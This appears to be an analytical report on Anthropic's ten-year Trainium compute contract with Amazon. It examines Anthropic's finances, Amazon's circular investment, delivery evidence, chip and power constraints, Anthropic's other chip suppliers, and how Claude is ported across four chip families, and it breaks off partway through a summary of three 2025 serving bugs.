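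Anthropic has enough money to get through a bad year, but several years without growth would use up most of it. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until then, it would total about $288 billion. Covering the $163 billion gap would take about three quarters of the cash, short-term investments and listing proceeds, before any other expenses.

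This is a harsh test, because Anthropic could drop some of its commitments. As of 2 November, about $213.8 billion of the total could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. The Amazon minimum is much firmer. But Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, fungible pool" (prospectus, quoted in Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If demand fell, it could end the flexible contracts first and move their work to the chips it has to pay for anyway, so Amazon's chips would be among the last to sit idle.

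Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the general objection in December 2025. He said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and may be unable to pay if it arranges too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the forecast, and a company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year has little experience of what a bad outcome looks like. Amodei was also speaking before most of the current commitments existed.

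Anthropic has a better argument for a large long-term commitment in its third-quarter loss. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It had bought expensive capacity at short notice because it had too little under long contracts. A larger long-term commitment would have saved it money, at least in that quarter.

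Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more secure. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, much like its own contract with Amazon. By June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is roughly one year of the Amazon minimum, so for now these contracts cover only a small part of what Anthropic owes.

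### Is Amazon paying for its own sales?

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends money at Amazon. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had put in $18 billion, according to EconoTimes:

| When | What Amazon bought | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to 2025 | Convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) | $8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Series G preferred stock, at signing | $5 billion |
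| Second quarter of 2026 | Series H preferred stock, from the $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Not yet invested | To follow as Anthropic meets the capacity milestones | Up to $15 billion |

Amazon has paid $10 billion of the $25 billion it offered in April. According to Amazon's July filing, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the remaining facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to draw the money.

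Critics call arrangements like this circular. Amazon buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic uses the cash to rent Amazon's chips, and AWS records the rent as sales. The chips help Anthropic grow, so other investors pay more for its shares, and Amazon records a gain on the shares it already owns. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In the second, its net income included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, which Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) attribute primarily to the same investment. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* (2026) questions whether investors were pricing Amazon's business or its Anthropic stake.

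As of 30 September, Amazon valued that stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) breaks this down into $146.2 billion of convertible notes and $92.5 billion of nonvoting preferred stock. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less. Some difference is normal because a company valuing its own debt must account for its own credit risk, but neither company has explained the size of this one.

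The stock market has since valued Anthropic more highly than either of them. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Amazon's valuations imply that its notes and stock correspond to about 3.5 billion shares, which would be worth around $290 billion at the offer price and almost $390 billion at the opening price.

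The main weakness of the objection is that Amazon's investment would cover less than a third of Anthropic's minimum. Even if Amazon invests everything it has offered since 2023, the total will be $33 billion, or 30 percent. The other $77 billion has to come from customers and other investors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was nearly as much as Amazon's total investment to date. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, including Amazon's, but most of that money came from other businesses paying for Claude.

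Amazon doesn't seem to need an artificial customer either. The Anthropic minimum averages $2.75 billion a quarter, about 6 percent of AWS's third-quarter sales. On Amazon's October earnings call, Jassy said the company was installing an AI accelerator roughly every 14 seconds and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). He has an interest in describing demand as strong, but AWS's 39 percent sales growth in a year supports his account.

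Amazon's investment also gives it little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon's Anthropic stock has no vote in ordinary matters, and the investment agreement limits Amazon's ownership to 12 percent, though Amazon can waive the limit. Any investment above the limit remains an interest-free loan.

The counter-case does not remove the concentration of risk. PitchBook (2026) warns that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest revenue counterparties, so a retreat by either would hurt Anthropic on both counts. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could likewise lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

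Amazon's stake in Anthropic may also lead it to enforce the contract less strictly than the terms allow. At AWS's average margin, $110 billion of sales would bring Amazon about $43 billion of operating income over ten years, while its unrealized gain on Anthropic is already about $220 billion. Amazon would have little reason to push a struggling Anthropic towards bankruptcy over a missed minimum and might well prefer to renegotiate, though Anthropic cannot count on that.

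### The share of AWS's backlog

Cloud companies report a backlog, the value of signed contracts for services they have not yet provided. AWS's backlog was $578 billion on 30 September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19 percent of it. The true share may be slightly lower because Anthropic had already been spending under the contract for five months. At an even rate, it would have spent about $4.6 billion of the total by then.

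Anthropic accounts for close to a fifth of AWS's future contracted sales, but its minimum amounts to about 6 percent of current sales. The difference is mostly because Anthropic's contract runs for ten years, while many customers sign for much shorter periods. The true-up makes this part of the backlog firmer than most, as long as Anthropic can pay. Amazon can't record the sales until it builds the capacity and hands it over.

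## How much has been delivered, and what limits the rest?

Anthropic has received at least some of the new Trainium capacity, but as of early December 2026 neither company appears to have published how much. The April schedule called for nearly 1 GW by the end of the year. Outsiders can check progress only indirectly, from satellite images, how fast Amazon is installing chips, and what Anthropic spends on computing elsewhere.

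### The April schedule against the evidence

| Anthropic's schedule in April | Evidence by early December |
| --- | --- |
| "Significant" Trainium2 in the second quarter | Epoch AI's figures imply about two more buildings at New Carlisle between late March and November |
| "Meaningful compute" within three months | Anthropic loosened usage limits on 6 May, but credited SpaceX along with its other recent deals |
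| Trainium3 at scale later in 2026 | Anthropic was using Trainium3 by October, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Nearly 1 GW by the end of the year | None that measures it directly |

Amazon's results show that AWS added a lot of capacity. AWS sales rose from $37.6 billion in the first quarter, as Amazon reported, to $46.0 billion in the third. A full gigawatt of Trainium3 at AWS's average margin would bring in roughly $3 billion a quarter, so the increase is large enough to include one. But it also includes revenue from Nvidia rentals, storage and all other customers, and Anthropic's share is unknown.

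AWS chief executive Matt Garman's keynote at re:Invent on 1 December was mostly about future hardware. The list of his statements about chips in Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, includes a date for Trainium4 and a plan for more Nvidia GPUs, but nothing about deliveries to Anthropic.

Epoch AI, which tracks the New Carlisle campus independently, estimates that it had 16 working buildings in late March, with computing power equivalent to about 0.91 GW of Trainium2 IT power. By its estimates, this rose to 1.04 GW in November. The increase of about 0.12 GW, or two buildings, is only an eighth of what Anthropic expected from Amazon by the end of the year.

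The same estimates suggest that none of the campus's Trainium3 buildings had opened by November. Epoch AI expects the last 14 buildings to hold those chips and to need 888 megawatts. Adding that to the 1,037 megawatts already running gives 1.9 gigawatts, Epoch AI's figure for the finished campus, so the running total must not include any of the 14. The Trainium3 chips Anthropic was using in October were therefore probably at other sites, unless Amazon put some in buildings that Epoch AI counts as Trainium2.

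If Amazon is on schedule, most of the new capacity must be outside New Carlisle, at sites that neither company named in April. That is plausible, since by one account Project Rainier already had chips in Mississippi and Pennsylvania. But New Carlisle is the best-documented site, and it provides little evidence that the gigawatt is arriving.

### How fast is Amazon installing chips?

Jassy's remark in October that Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds allows another rough check:

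31.5 million seconds per year ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million accelerators per year

That presumably includes Nvidia's chips. According to Haranas, AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, or about a million a year. If the mix in 2026 was similar, Amazon was installing about 1.25 million Trainium chips a year. That would be about 840,000 chips for all customers between May and December.

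| If all 840,000 chips were | Power, counting IT equipment only | Power, counting the whole facility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainium2 | 0.7 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Trainium3 | 1.0 GW | 1.2 GW |

So delivering nearly 1 GW to Anthropic on time would take most or all of the Trainium chips that Amazon installed in those eight months. Amazon could do this because Anthropic is one of the largest users and OpenAI's commitment does not start until 2027, but it would leave very little for anyone else. The estimate is crude because the Nvidia figure is a plan and Amazon may have been installing chips more slowly in the spring. On this evidence, I think the schedule is possible but tight.

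### What Anthropic bought in the meantime

The clearest sign that Anthropic was still short of computing is its reliance on short-term commitments. According to its amended prospectus, it used $5.0 billion of computing under such commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total compute and infrastructure cost. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic gave no amount in the original filing, where it said only that short-term computing "typically carries a higher cost per unit".

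Most of it probably came from SpaceX. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, more than three times the yearly average of the Amazon minimum.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs, fell from 19 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third. The company attributed the fall primarily to short-term computing. On revenue of $17.0 billion, four percentage points is about $680 million.

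The full premium was probably much larger than the drop in margin suggests, because Anthropic was also using its chips more efficiently, which hid part of the extra cost, and had already started renting from SpaceX in the second quarter. At SpaceX's price for its Memphis data centre, $5.0 billion buys about 0.4 GW for three months. The same power in Trainium3 chips, at AWS's average margin, would cost roughly $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. The real saving would differ, because the two sets of chips may do different amounts of computing with the same power and Anthropic may have paid other suppliers less than SpaceX charges. But even half the saving these figures imply would have turned Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million into a profit.

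None of this proves that Amazon delivered late. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was about seven and a half times its level at the end of 2025, so a supplier that kept to a schedule from April could still have fallen behind demand. Anthropic also buys computing from several other companies, any of which might have delivered late. When Anthropic describes how it will replace the short-term capacity, it cites Anthropic Direct, its programme of leasing chips in dedicated data centres, rather than AWS.

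Either side can give 90 days' notice on the first SpaceX contract from January 2027 and on the second from March. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because its contracts cost the most and are the easiest to leave. If Anthropic gives notice early in the year, its long-term capacity has probably caught up with demand, but if it keeps paying, the shortage is probably continuing.

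### Chip manufacturing

Amazon designs Trainium but relies on TSMC to make it. Each Trainium3 package contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, so filling 5 GW with Trainium3 would take about 7 to 8 million dies. After making the dies, the factories mount them next to stacks of memory in a single package, and a shortage at either step delays the finished chip.

Peter DeSantis, who runs the Amazon organization that includes Annapurna, has said it is difficult to secure enough supply for the next Trainium chip. Bloomberg reported this on 29 November, and Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) relays it from a summary by TrendForce. TrendForce names TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as the main constraint. The account is third-hand, but it fits what TSMC's chairman has said about the company's shortage of capacity.

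DeSantis's comment is about the next generation, presumably Trainium4, so it explains little about deliveries in 2026. It matters more for later years, when Anthropic would take most of its 5 GW. Amazon must also split its 3-nanometre supply between Trainium3 and its Graviton5 CPUs, and Anthropic wants both.

A second manufacturer would help, but not soon. Voltgrid News reports that Amazon may order a later Graviton CPU from Samsung starting in 2028. That could free some of Amazon's capacity at TSMC for Trainium. Moving Trainium itself would be slower, because engineers have to adapt a design to each manufacturer's process and test it again.

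### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and every major AI chip company wants it. At 144 GB per chip, 5 GW of Trainium3 would need 490 to 590 million gigabytes. Trainium4 will have twice as much memory per chip.

On its October earnings call, Amazon listed supply problems that could affect its forecast, and memory was the only component it singled out, according to the transcript 鲍 published. Jassy also said that the cost of memory and other key parts was rising, but that margins on AI services were improving.

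These statements are stronger evidence of high memory prices than of missing chips. A company with customers waiting will usually pay more for memory rather than leave a finished building empty. Amazon did not say in those remarks how many Trainium servers a lack of memory has delayed. It could still pass the extra cost on to Anthropic if their contract allows price increases, but the pricing terms are not public.

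### Construction and its cost

Amazon put up seven buildings at New Carlisle within about nine months of starting construction, and another nine in the following nine months. The slower pace since March probably has more to do with permits and site preparation than with construction itself, because the remaining buildings appear to be the ones that need permission to fill wetlands.

Money is a less visible limit. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole New Carlisle campus at $72.9 billion, including chips, which works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the full 5 GW would cost Amazon $160 billion to $190 billion. That is more than 70 percent of Amazon's planned investment for 2026, which also covers robots and satellites.

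*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon invested $128 billion in 2025, planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 and raised that plan to $220 billion in July. Its shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading on the October results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon will still invest "meaningfully more in 2027" and has planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters.

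Amazon depends less on outside builders than some of Anthropic's other suppliers do. Jassy told investors that Amazon owns most of its data-centre capacity or leases it for long periods. A landlord's failure to get a loan is therefore less likely to delay Anthropic's chips.

### Electricity

A finished data centre can't run until a utility can power it. The utility first has to study whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and then often has to build substations or new lines, which can take longer than building the data centre. Companies therefore look for sites with spare power and open large campuses a few buildings at a time.

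Amazon says AWS added 3.9 GW of power in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. The nearly 1 GW for Anthropic is about a quarter of what AWS added in 2025, and the full 5 GW would take AWS about 15 months to add at that pace. Amazon is adding enough power overall to serve the contract, but AWS needs that power for all its customers and servers, and Jassy wrote that it was still turning away demand because it lacked capacity.

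The April announcements named no sites, so outsiders cannot check whether a utility has agreed to supply them or when. Amazon's other large project in northern Indiana, at 2.4 GW, could hold almost half of the 5 GW, but neither company has tied it to Anthropic.

Who pays is clear only in Indiana, because of the settlement there on large new customers. Other states have their own regulators and rules. In every state, the utility bills Amazon rather than Anthropic, because Anthropic is buying a cloud service. Higher power costs would reach Anthropic only through Amazon's prices.

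A delay caused by lack of power would also set Anthropic back less than it seems. Amazon says Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, according to Haranas. If so, a gigawatt of capacity that opens in 2028 with Trainium4 chips could do about twice as much work as one that opens today, and Anthropic might reasonably choose to take part of its capacity late. Waiting wouldn't help with a shortage in 2026, when Anthropic was paying SpaceX's prices.

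### Who else wants Trainium?

Customers had reserved nearly all of Amazon's Trainium3 supply by the end of April 2026, days after the Anthropic deal. *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (MarketBeat, 2026) puts total Trainium commitments at more than $225 billion at that point. By late October, AWS had little capacity of any kind left to sell. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) cites Jassy as saying that capacity was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027.

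Prices fit the same pattern. Short-term rentals of older Trainium chips cost more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, according to Jassy's remarks in 鲍's transcript. Cloud companies normally charge less for a chip once a better one is available.

| Customer | Known demand for Trainium | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 GW | 2026 |
| OpenAI | About 2 GW | 2027 |
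| Users of Amazon Bedrock | No figure in gigawatts, but Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier | Already using it |
| Other companies, such as Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq | No figure | Already customers |
| Buyers outside AWS | Amazon has named none | Late 2027 |

OpenAI is the main competitor for the chips. Its agreement with Amazon came about two months before Anthropic's, and The Next Web describes the two as having the same structure: Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to spend about $100 billion on AWS. Together, the two companies' commitments to AWS nearly equal the $225 billion total for Trainium, though some of their money will go to other AWS services. OpenAI's demand may have grown since then. In October, Amazon listed it among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since July, but didn't say what it had bought.

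If Anthropic receives its first gigawatt on time, Amazon will still have up to 4 GW to deliver to Anthropic and 2 GW to OpenAI. At the estimated rate of 1.25 million Trainium chips a year, that would take three to four years, even if no other customer got any. Amazon will probably speed up, given its spending plans. The limits on delivery still matter because Anthropic wants the capacity well before 2036, when its contract requires it to have taken the rest. Delivering 4 GW evenly until then looks easy, at less than half a gigawatt a year.

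Bedrock only partly competes with Anthropic for Trainium chips. Many Bedrock customers use Claude, and running Claude for them on Trainium earns money for both Anthropic and Amazon. But Bedrock now also offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 and several Chinese models, and any Trainium chips Amazon uses for these could otherwise run Claude. The new Trainium3SR system will also need Trainium3 chips, and Dotson reports that Amazon will add more capacity for it over the next few months.

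Voltgrid News, again relaying Bloomberg, reports that Amazon is offering discounts and incentives to win corporate customers for Trainium. This doesn't fit well with a shortage, since a seller that has run out of stock has no need for discounts. The most likely explanation is that Amazon is recruiting customers for the future, because a handful of customers use most of its Trainium chips and both Anthropic and OpenAI are developing their own. Companies that have built their software for Nvidia also need an incentive to rewrite it.

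### Selling the chips outside AWS

Until now, customers could only rent Trainium from AWS. Jassy said in October that Amazon intends to start selling the chips in late 2027 for use outside AWS. Bloomberg reported that Amazon plans to sell complete systems and is already testing them in data centres that AWS did not build, with networking equipment from other companies.

Whether selling systems to outsiders would hurt Anthropic depends on what limits Amazon by then. If Amazon has plenty of chips but too few buildings with power, selling the surplus would not hurt Anthropic, because the buyers supply their own buildings and electricity. But if TSMC cannot make enough chips, each system sold to an outsider leaves Amazon with one fewer to install for AWS customers.

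The plan is weak evidence that Amazon expects to have chips to spare. Chen (2026), in the DIGITIMES report *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links the decision to Amazon's capacity at TSMC. That is hard to reconcile with DeSantis's worries about supply, unless Amazon expects its allocation to grow substantially by the end of 2027. Profit may be the simpler motive. Xie and colleagues argue that other chip sellers charge such large markups that Amazon can undercut them and still make a good profit, and Annapurna now has a profit and loss account separate from AWS's.

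Xie and colleagues also write that the chips sold to outsiders will be Trainium3. Amazon expects the first Trainium4 servers to enter production in the second half of 2027, so it might sell Trainium3 to outsiders while AWS customers such as Anthropic move to Trainium4. Even then, if TSMC makes both chips on its 3-nanometre lines, they would compete for the same capacity.

Anthropic could buy Trainium chips itself. It already leases chips for dedicated data centres and could in principle put Trainium there, where its engineers could reuse the code they have written for AWS. The April agreement gives it an option to "purchase" future generations of Amazon's chips, but that could just mean renting them. Neither company has said whether hardware Anthropic bought outright would count toward the 5 GW or the minimum payment.

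### Does Anthropic come first?

Nothing in the April announcements or the disclosed parts of the prospectus gives Anthropic priority over other Trainium customers. Anthropic did not publish the contract, which might contain such a term, so for now any claim that Anthropic has priority is a guess about Amazon's incentives.

Those incentives somewhat favor Anthropic. Amazon valued its stake in the company at $238.7 billion in September, and a shortage that drove users away from Claude would reduce that value. Amazon also worked with Anthropic's engineers on the chips, so Anthropic is ready to use new hardware the day it is installed. But Amazon has also put $50 billion into OpenAI, and keeping OpenAI waiting would damage that investment.

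Jassy wrote that two large AWS customers had each asked to buy all of Amazon's Graviton capacity for 2026, and that Amazon refused because other customers needed it. If Amazon treats Trainium the same way, no customer will get as much as it wants while supplies are short, however much it has promised to spend.

Anthropic's main advantage so far has been that its deliveries began in 2026, a year before OpenAI's, when it had few rivals of similar size for the chips. From 2027 Amazon will have to supply both companies and, by the end of that year, outside buyers as well. Any capacity that slips from 2026 into 2027 will therefore be harder for Anthropic to get.

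## Is Trainium Claude's main computing platform?

In its April announcement, Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". AWS rents out Nvidia GPUs, ordinary servers and storage as well as Trainium, so it could be Anthropic's main provider even if Trainium were not Claude's main chip.

### From a supplier to a chip

Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider in 2023 and its primary training partner in 2024, before the April 2026 deal. It used both labels again in October 2025, when it announced that it would rent more chips from Google. Anthropic had little reason to flatter Amazon in that announcement, which makes the labels more believable.

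The claim about the chip comes from the text around that sentence. The April announcement was mostly about Trainium, and in it Jassy described a commitment to run Anthropic's models "on AWS Trainium for the next decade". He did not call Trainium the main or only platform. Other accounts then combined the claims about the supplier and the chip. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, says the North American core of Anthropic's computing relies on the AWS agreement for Trainium, alongside several other suppliers.

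AWS could be Anthropic's largest supplier of computing without Trainium being its most-used chip. Suppose AWS provided 45 percent of Anthropic's computing and Google provided 30 percent, all of it on TPUs. If only 60 percent of the AWS share ran on Trainium, Trainium would provide 27 percent of the total, less than the TPU. Trainium's actual share of the AWS capacity is probably much higher than 60 percent, though neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said how many Nvidia GPUs Anthropic rents from AWS.

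The best argument for the stronger claim is Trainium's share of Anthropic's computing when the companies were negotiating the deal. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. A million of them equal about 657,000 Nvidia H100s by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s from all its suppliers at that time, so a million Trainium2 chips would have provided about 55 percent of the total.

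Trainium's share is even higher when measured by power. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on a report by The Information, puts Anthropic's total at 1.4 GW in 2025. A million Trainium2 chips need 0.9 to 1 GW, or roughly two thirds of that. The share should be higher by power than by arithmetic, because Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than most of its rivals. By either measure, Trainium was Claude's main platform at the end of 2025.

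### The other suppliers

Anthropic has since signed several agreements as large as Amazon's. It already had a deal from October 2025 for up to a million of Google's TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due in 2026. In April 2026 it agreed to take more TPUs from Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design them. According to the website Penchan, the capacity was given as "multiple gigawatts" in the announcement, about 3.5 GW in Broadcom's filings, and 5 GW in Anthropic's funding announcement in May. According to inter.capital, the capacity is due between 2027 and 2031.

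SpaceX supplies Nvidia GPUs. The first agreement covers more than 220,000 GPUs at the Colossus site in Memphis, according to PitchBook. Anthropic later signed for more, and Zinner reports that the company expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. At the Memphis price, the full monthly bill of $3.1 billion would pay for about 0.7 GW. Microsoft also rents GPUs to Anthropic, under a contract whose minimum spending period began in November.

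The fourth kind of chip is AMD's. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that the first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027 and that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic was already using an older AMD chip, the MI355X, when it signed the deal in July.

| | Trainium | Google TPUs | Nvidia GPUs | AMD GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
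| Main suppliers | Amazon | Google, Broadcom | SpaceX, Microsoft | AMD |
| Money committed | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | At least $121.3 billion to 2033, plus an estimated $125–150 billion | Up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft | No total published |
| Power under contract | Up to 5 GW, plus about 1 GW in use before the deal | About 6 GW | About 0.7 GW from SpaceX, others unclear | 2 GW |
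| Running in December 2026 | About 2 GW if Amazon kept to its schedule | Over 1 GW planned for the year | About 0.7 GW from SpaceX, plus others | Some MI355X chips |
| Due in 2027 or later | About 4 GW, with no public timetable | 3.5 to 5 GW | More from Microsoft, while SpaceX's could end | 2 GW |

The dollar figures for Amazon and Google cover cloud services in general, so part of the money will go to things other than accelerators.

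### Money and gigawatts

Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is slightly larger than its commitment to Amazon. Sean puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, as of the prospectus amendment of 2 November, and Amazon's minimum is about 12 percent of that. Anthropic must spend Google's minimum about three years sooner, so it averages $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11 billion for Amazon.

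The extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 widens the gap. Anthropic estimates it at $125 billion to $150 billion and leaves it out of its table of obligations. Google is only one of the suppliers. This capacity brings Anthropic's planned spending on TPUs and other Google services to between $246 billion and $271 billion, more than twice the Amazon minimum.

However, spending is a poor guide to how much computing Anthropic does on each type of chip. SpaceX charges several times as much per gigawatt as Trainium probably costs Anthropic, so comparing spending overstates Nvidia's share and understates Trainium's. Trainium's main attraction is its low price. The SpaceX figure is also a maximum that Anthropic can avoid by giving notice in 2027, while the Amazon figure is a minimum it has to pay.

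Power is a better measure, and Trainium ranks higher by it. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), citing The Information, reports 14.8 GW of agreements signed in the 11 months to September. It names Google and AWS as the largest suppliers, with 11 GW between them. If Amazon accounts for 5 GW of the 11, Google accounts for 6 GW, which matches the table.

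That gives TPUs about 40 percent of the newly contracted power and Trainium 34 percent. But Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 GW before October 2025, and much of that was probably Project Rainier. If so, the two chips have about the same total power. Amazon's 5 GW is also a maximum.

### Now and later

Parekh puts Anthropic's planned total at 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and more than 15 GW for 2028. If Amazon delivered on time, Trainium makes up about 2 GW of the 5 GW at the end of 2026, or 40 percent. SpaceX's GPUs account for about 0.7 GW, which leaves about 2.3 GW for TPUs, Microsoft, AMD and everything else. So Trainium is probably still the largest platform, but no longer a majority.

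In 8-bit arithmetic, Trainium's share would be lower, about 33 to 37 percent, because half of the Trainium capacity is still the older Trainium2. If Amazon delivered only half of its new gigawatt, TPUs could already be ahead.

Trainium seems unlikely to keep its lead from 2027 onward. The first AMD gigawatt and the new TPUs start arriving that year, while Amazon has published no schedule beyond 2026. For Trainium to make up 40 percent of a 15 GW fleet in 2028, Amazon would need to deliver the full 5 GW by then, about eight years before the contract ends, and Anthropic would have to keep all its older chips running.

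22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing to peak in 2027 and custom chips from Broadcom, which include TPUs, to exceed 70 percent by the end of the decade. The 70 percent figure seems too high, because Amazon's 5 GW and AMD's 2 GW would fit into the remaining 30 percent only if the whole fleet were larger than 23 GW, and Anthropic's known contracts total about 16 or 17 GW. The forecast could still be right if Anthropic signs for many more TPUs or uses little of its Trainium option, but a smaller shift toward TPUs is more likely.

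### Training and inference

The evidence that Trainium is mainly used for inference is stronger than the evidence that it is mainly used for training, although the phrase "primary training provider" suggests the opposite. Albergotti reported that most of the Trainium2 chips were doing inference in October 2025. A year later, the uses Chen and Patel named were serving customers and reinforcement-learning rollouts.

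Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. One type of chip could therefore handle most of Claude's customer use and still do a minority of Anthropic's total computing.

A rough calculation suggests that Trainium might have accounted for over half of what Anthropic spent on serving customers. That bill was less than a third of $8.9 billion, or under $3 billion. If a gigawatt of Trainium2 costs about as much to run as a gigawatt of Trainium3, Anthropic's million chips cost at least $3.2 billion over those six months. If more than half of them were serving customers, those chips cost more than $1.6 billion, which is over half of the bill. But "inference" in Albergotti's report may include rollouts and staff use of Claude,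 which Anthropic would presumably count as research.

The same ambiguity may explain how AWS can be the primary training provider when its chips mostly do inference. Much of a modern training run can consist of rollouts, which suit Trainium. There is much less evidence about which chips Anthropic uses for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic says only that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each workload to the most suitable chip.

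SpaceX's chips also went to inference first. Techopedia quotes Brown, the Anthropic co-founder, as writing in May that the company would start "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days. So Trainium's share has probably fallen since the spring even in serving customers, where its position seems strongest.

### How one model runs on four kinds of chip

A finished model is a very large set of parameters and a list of operations to perform with them. Those are the same on every chip, but nearly all the software that carries out the operations is different. Trainium programs go through Amazon's Neuron compiler, TPU programs through Google's XLA, and GPU programs through Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's ROCm. Moving a model to a new kind of chip generally takes five steps:

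1. Engineers convert the parameters to a number format that the chip can multiply quickly.
2. They split the model across a group of chips in a way that suits the wiring, which is different in a torus and in a switched rack.
3. They compile the operations and write kernels by hand for those that run too slowly.
4. They compare the results with those of a version they already trust.
5. They send the new version a small share of real requests before giving it more.

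The fourth step is harder than it sounds because two correct versions can give different answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In BF16, for example, the next number after 256 that the format can represent is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258:

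(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Accelerators usually add at higher precision than this, so the real differences are much smaller. But when two next tokens are almost equally likely, the model may rank "large" first on one chip and "big" first on another, and the rest of the answer depends on which is chosen. Models also normally pick among likely tokens partly at random, so even the same chip can give two different answers to one question.

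Engineers therefore cannot require identical text from both versions. They can check that the versions give similar next-token probabilities for the same prompts, and then compare their scores on coding or reasoning tests. Both checks can miss a bug that affects one answer in a thousand.

Once a model works on several chips, software has to decide where each job runs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" for this. It assigns work across cloud providers and all four chip families, and Anthropic says it took years of significant investment to build. The choices probably depend on which chips are free, what each would cost, how fast the user needs an answer and where the data may legally go.

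Contracts also affect which chips Anthropic uses. Because Anthropic owes Amazon the minimum regardless of use, Trainium's share of Claude's work would probably rise when demand is low and fall when Anthropic has to rent more chips from other suppliers.

Adding another type of chip now takes much less work. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that an Anthropic model wrote nearly all of the AMD kernels and shortened a job of up to 12 months to about three days. The three days covered only prefill (prompt processing) for a single model. Making decode fast is a separate task, and checking for rare errors takes time however quickly the code is written.

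### Three bugs in 2025

Anthropic has described in detail what can go wrong. In September 2025, when it was running Claude on three kinds of chip, it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains why many users had been getting worse answers since August. Three separate bugs had overlapped:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced its traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the figure was 16 percent.
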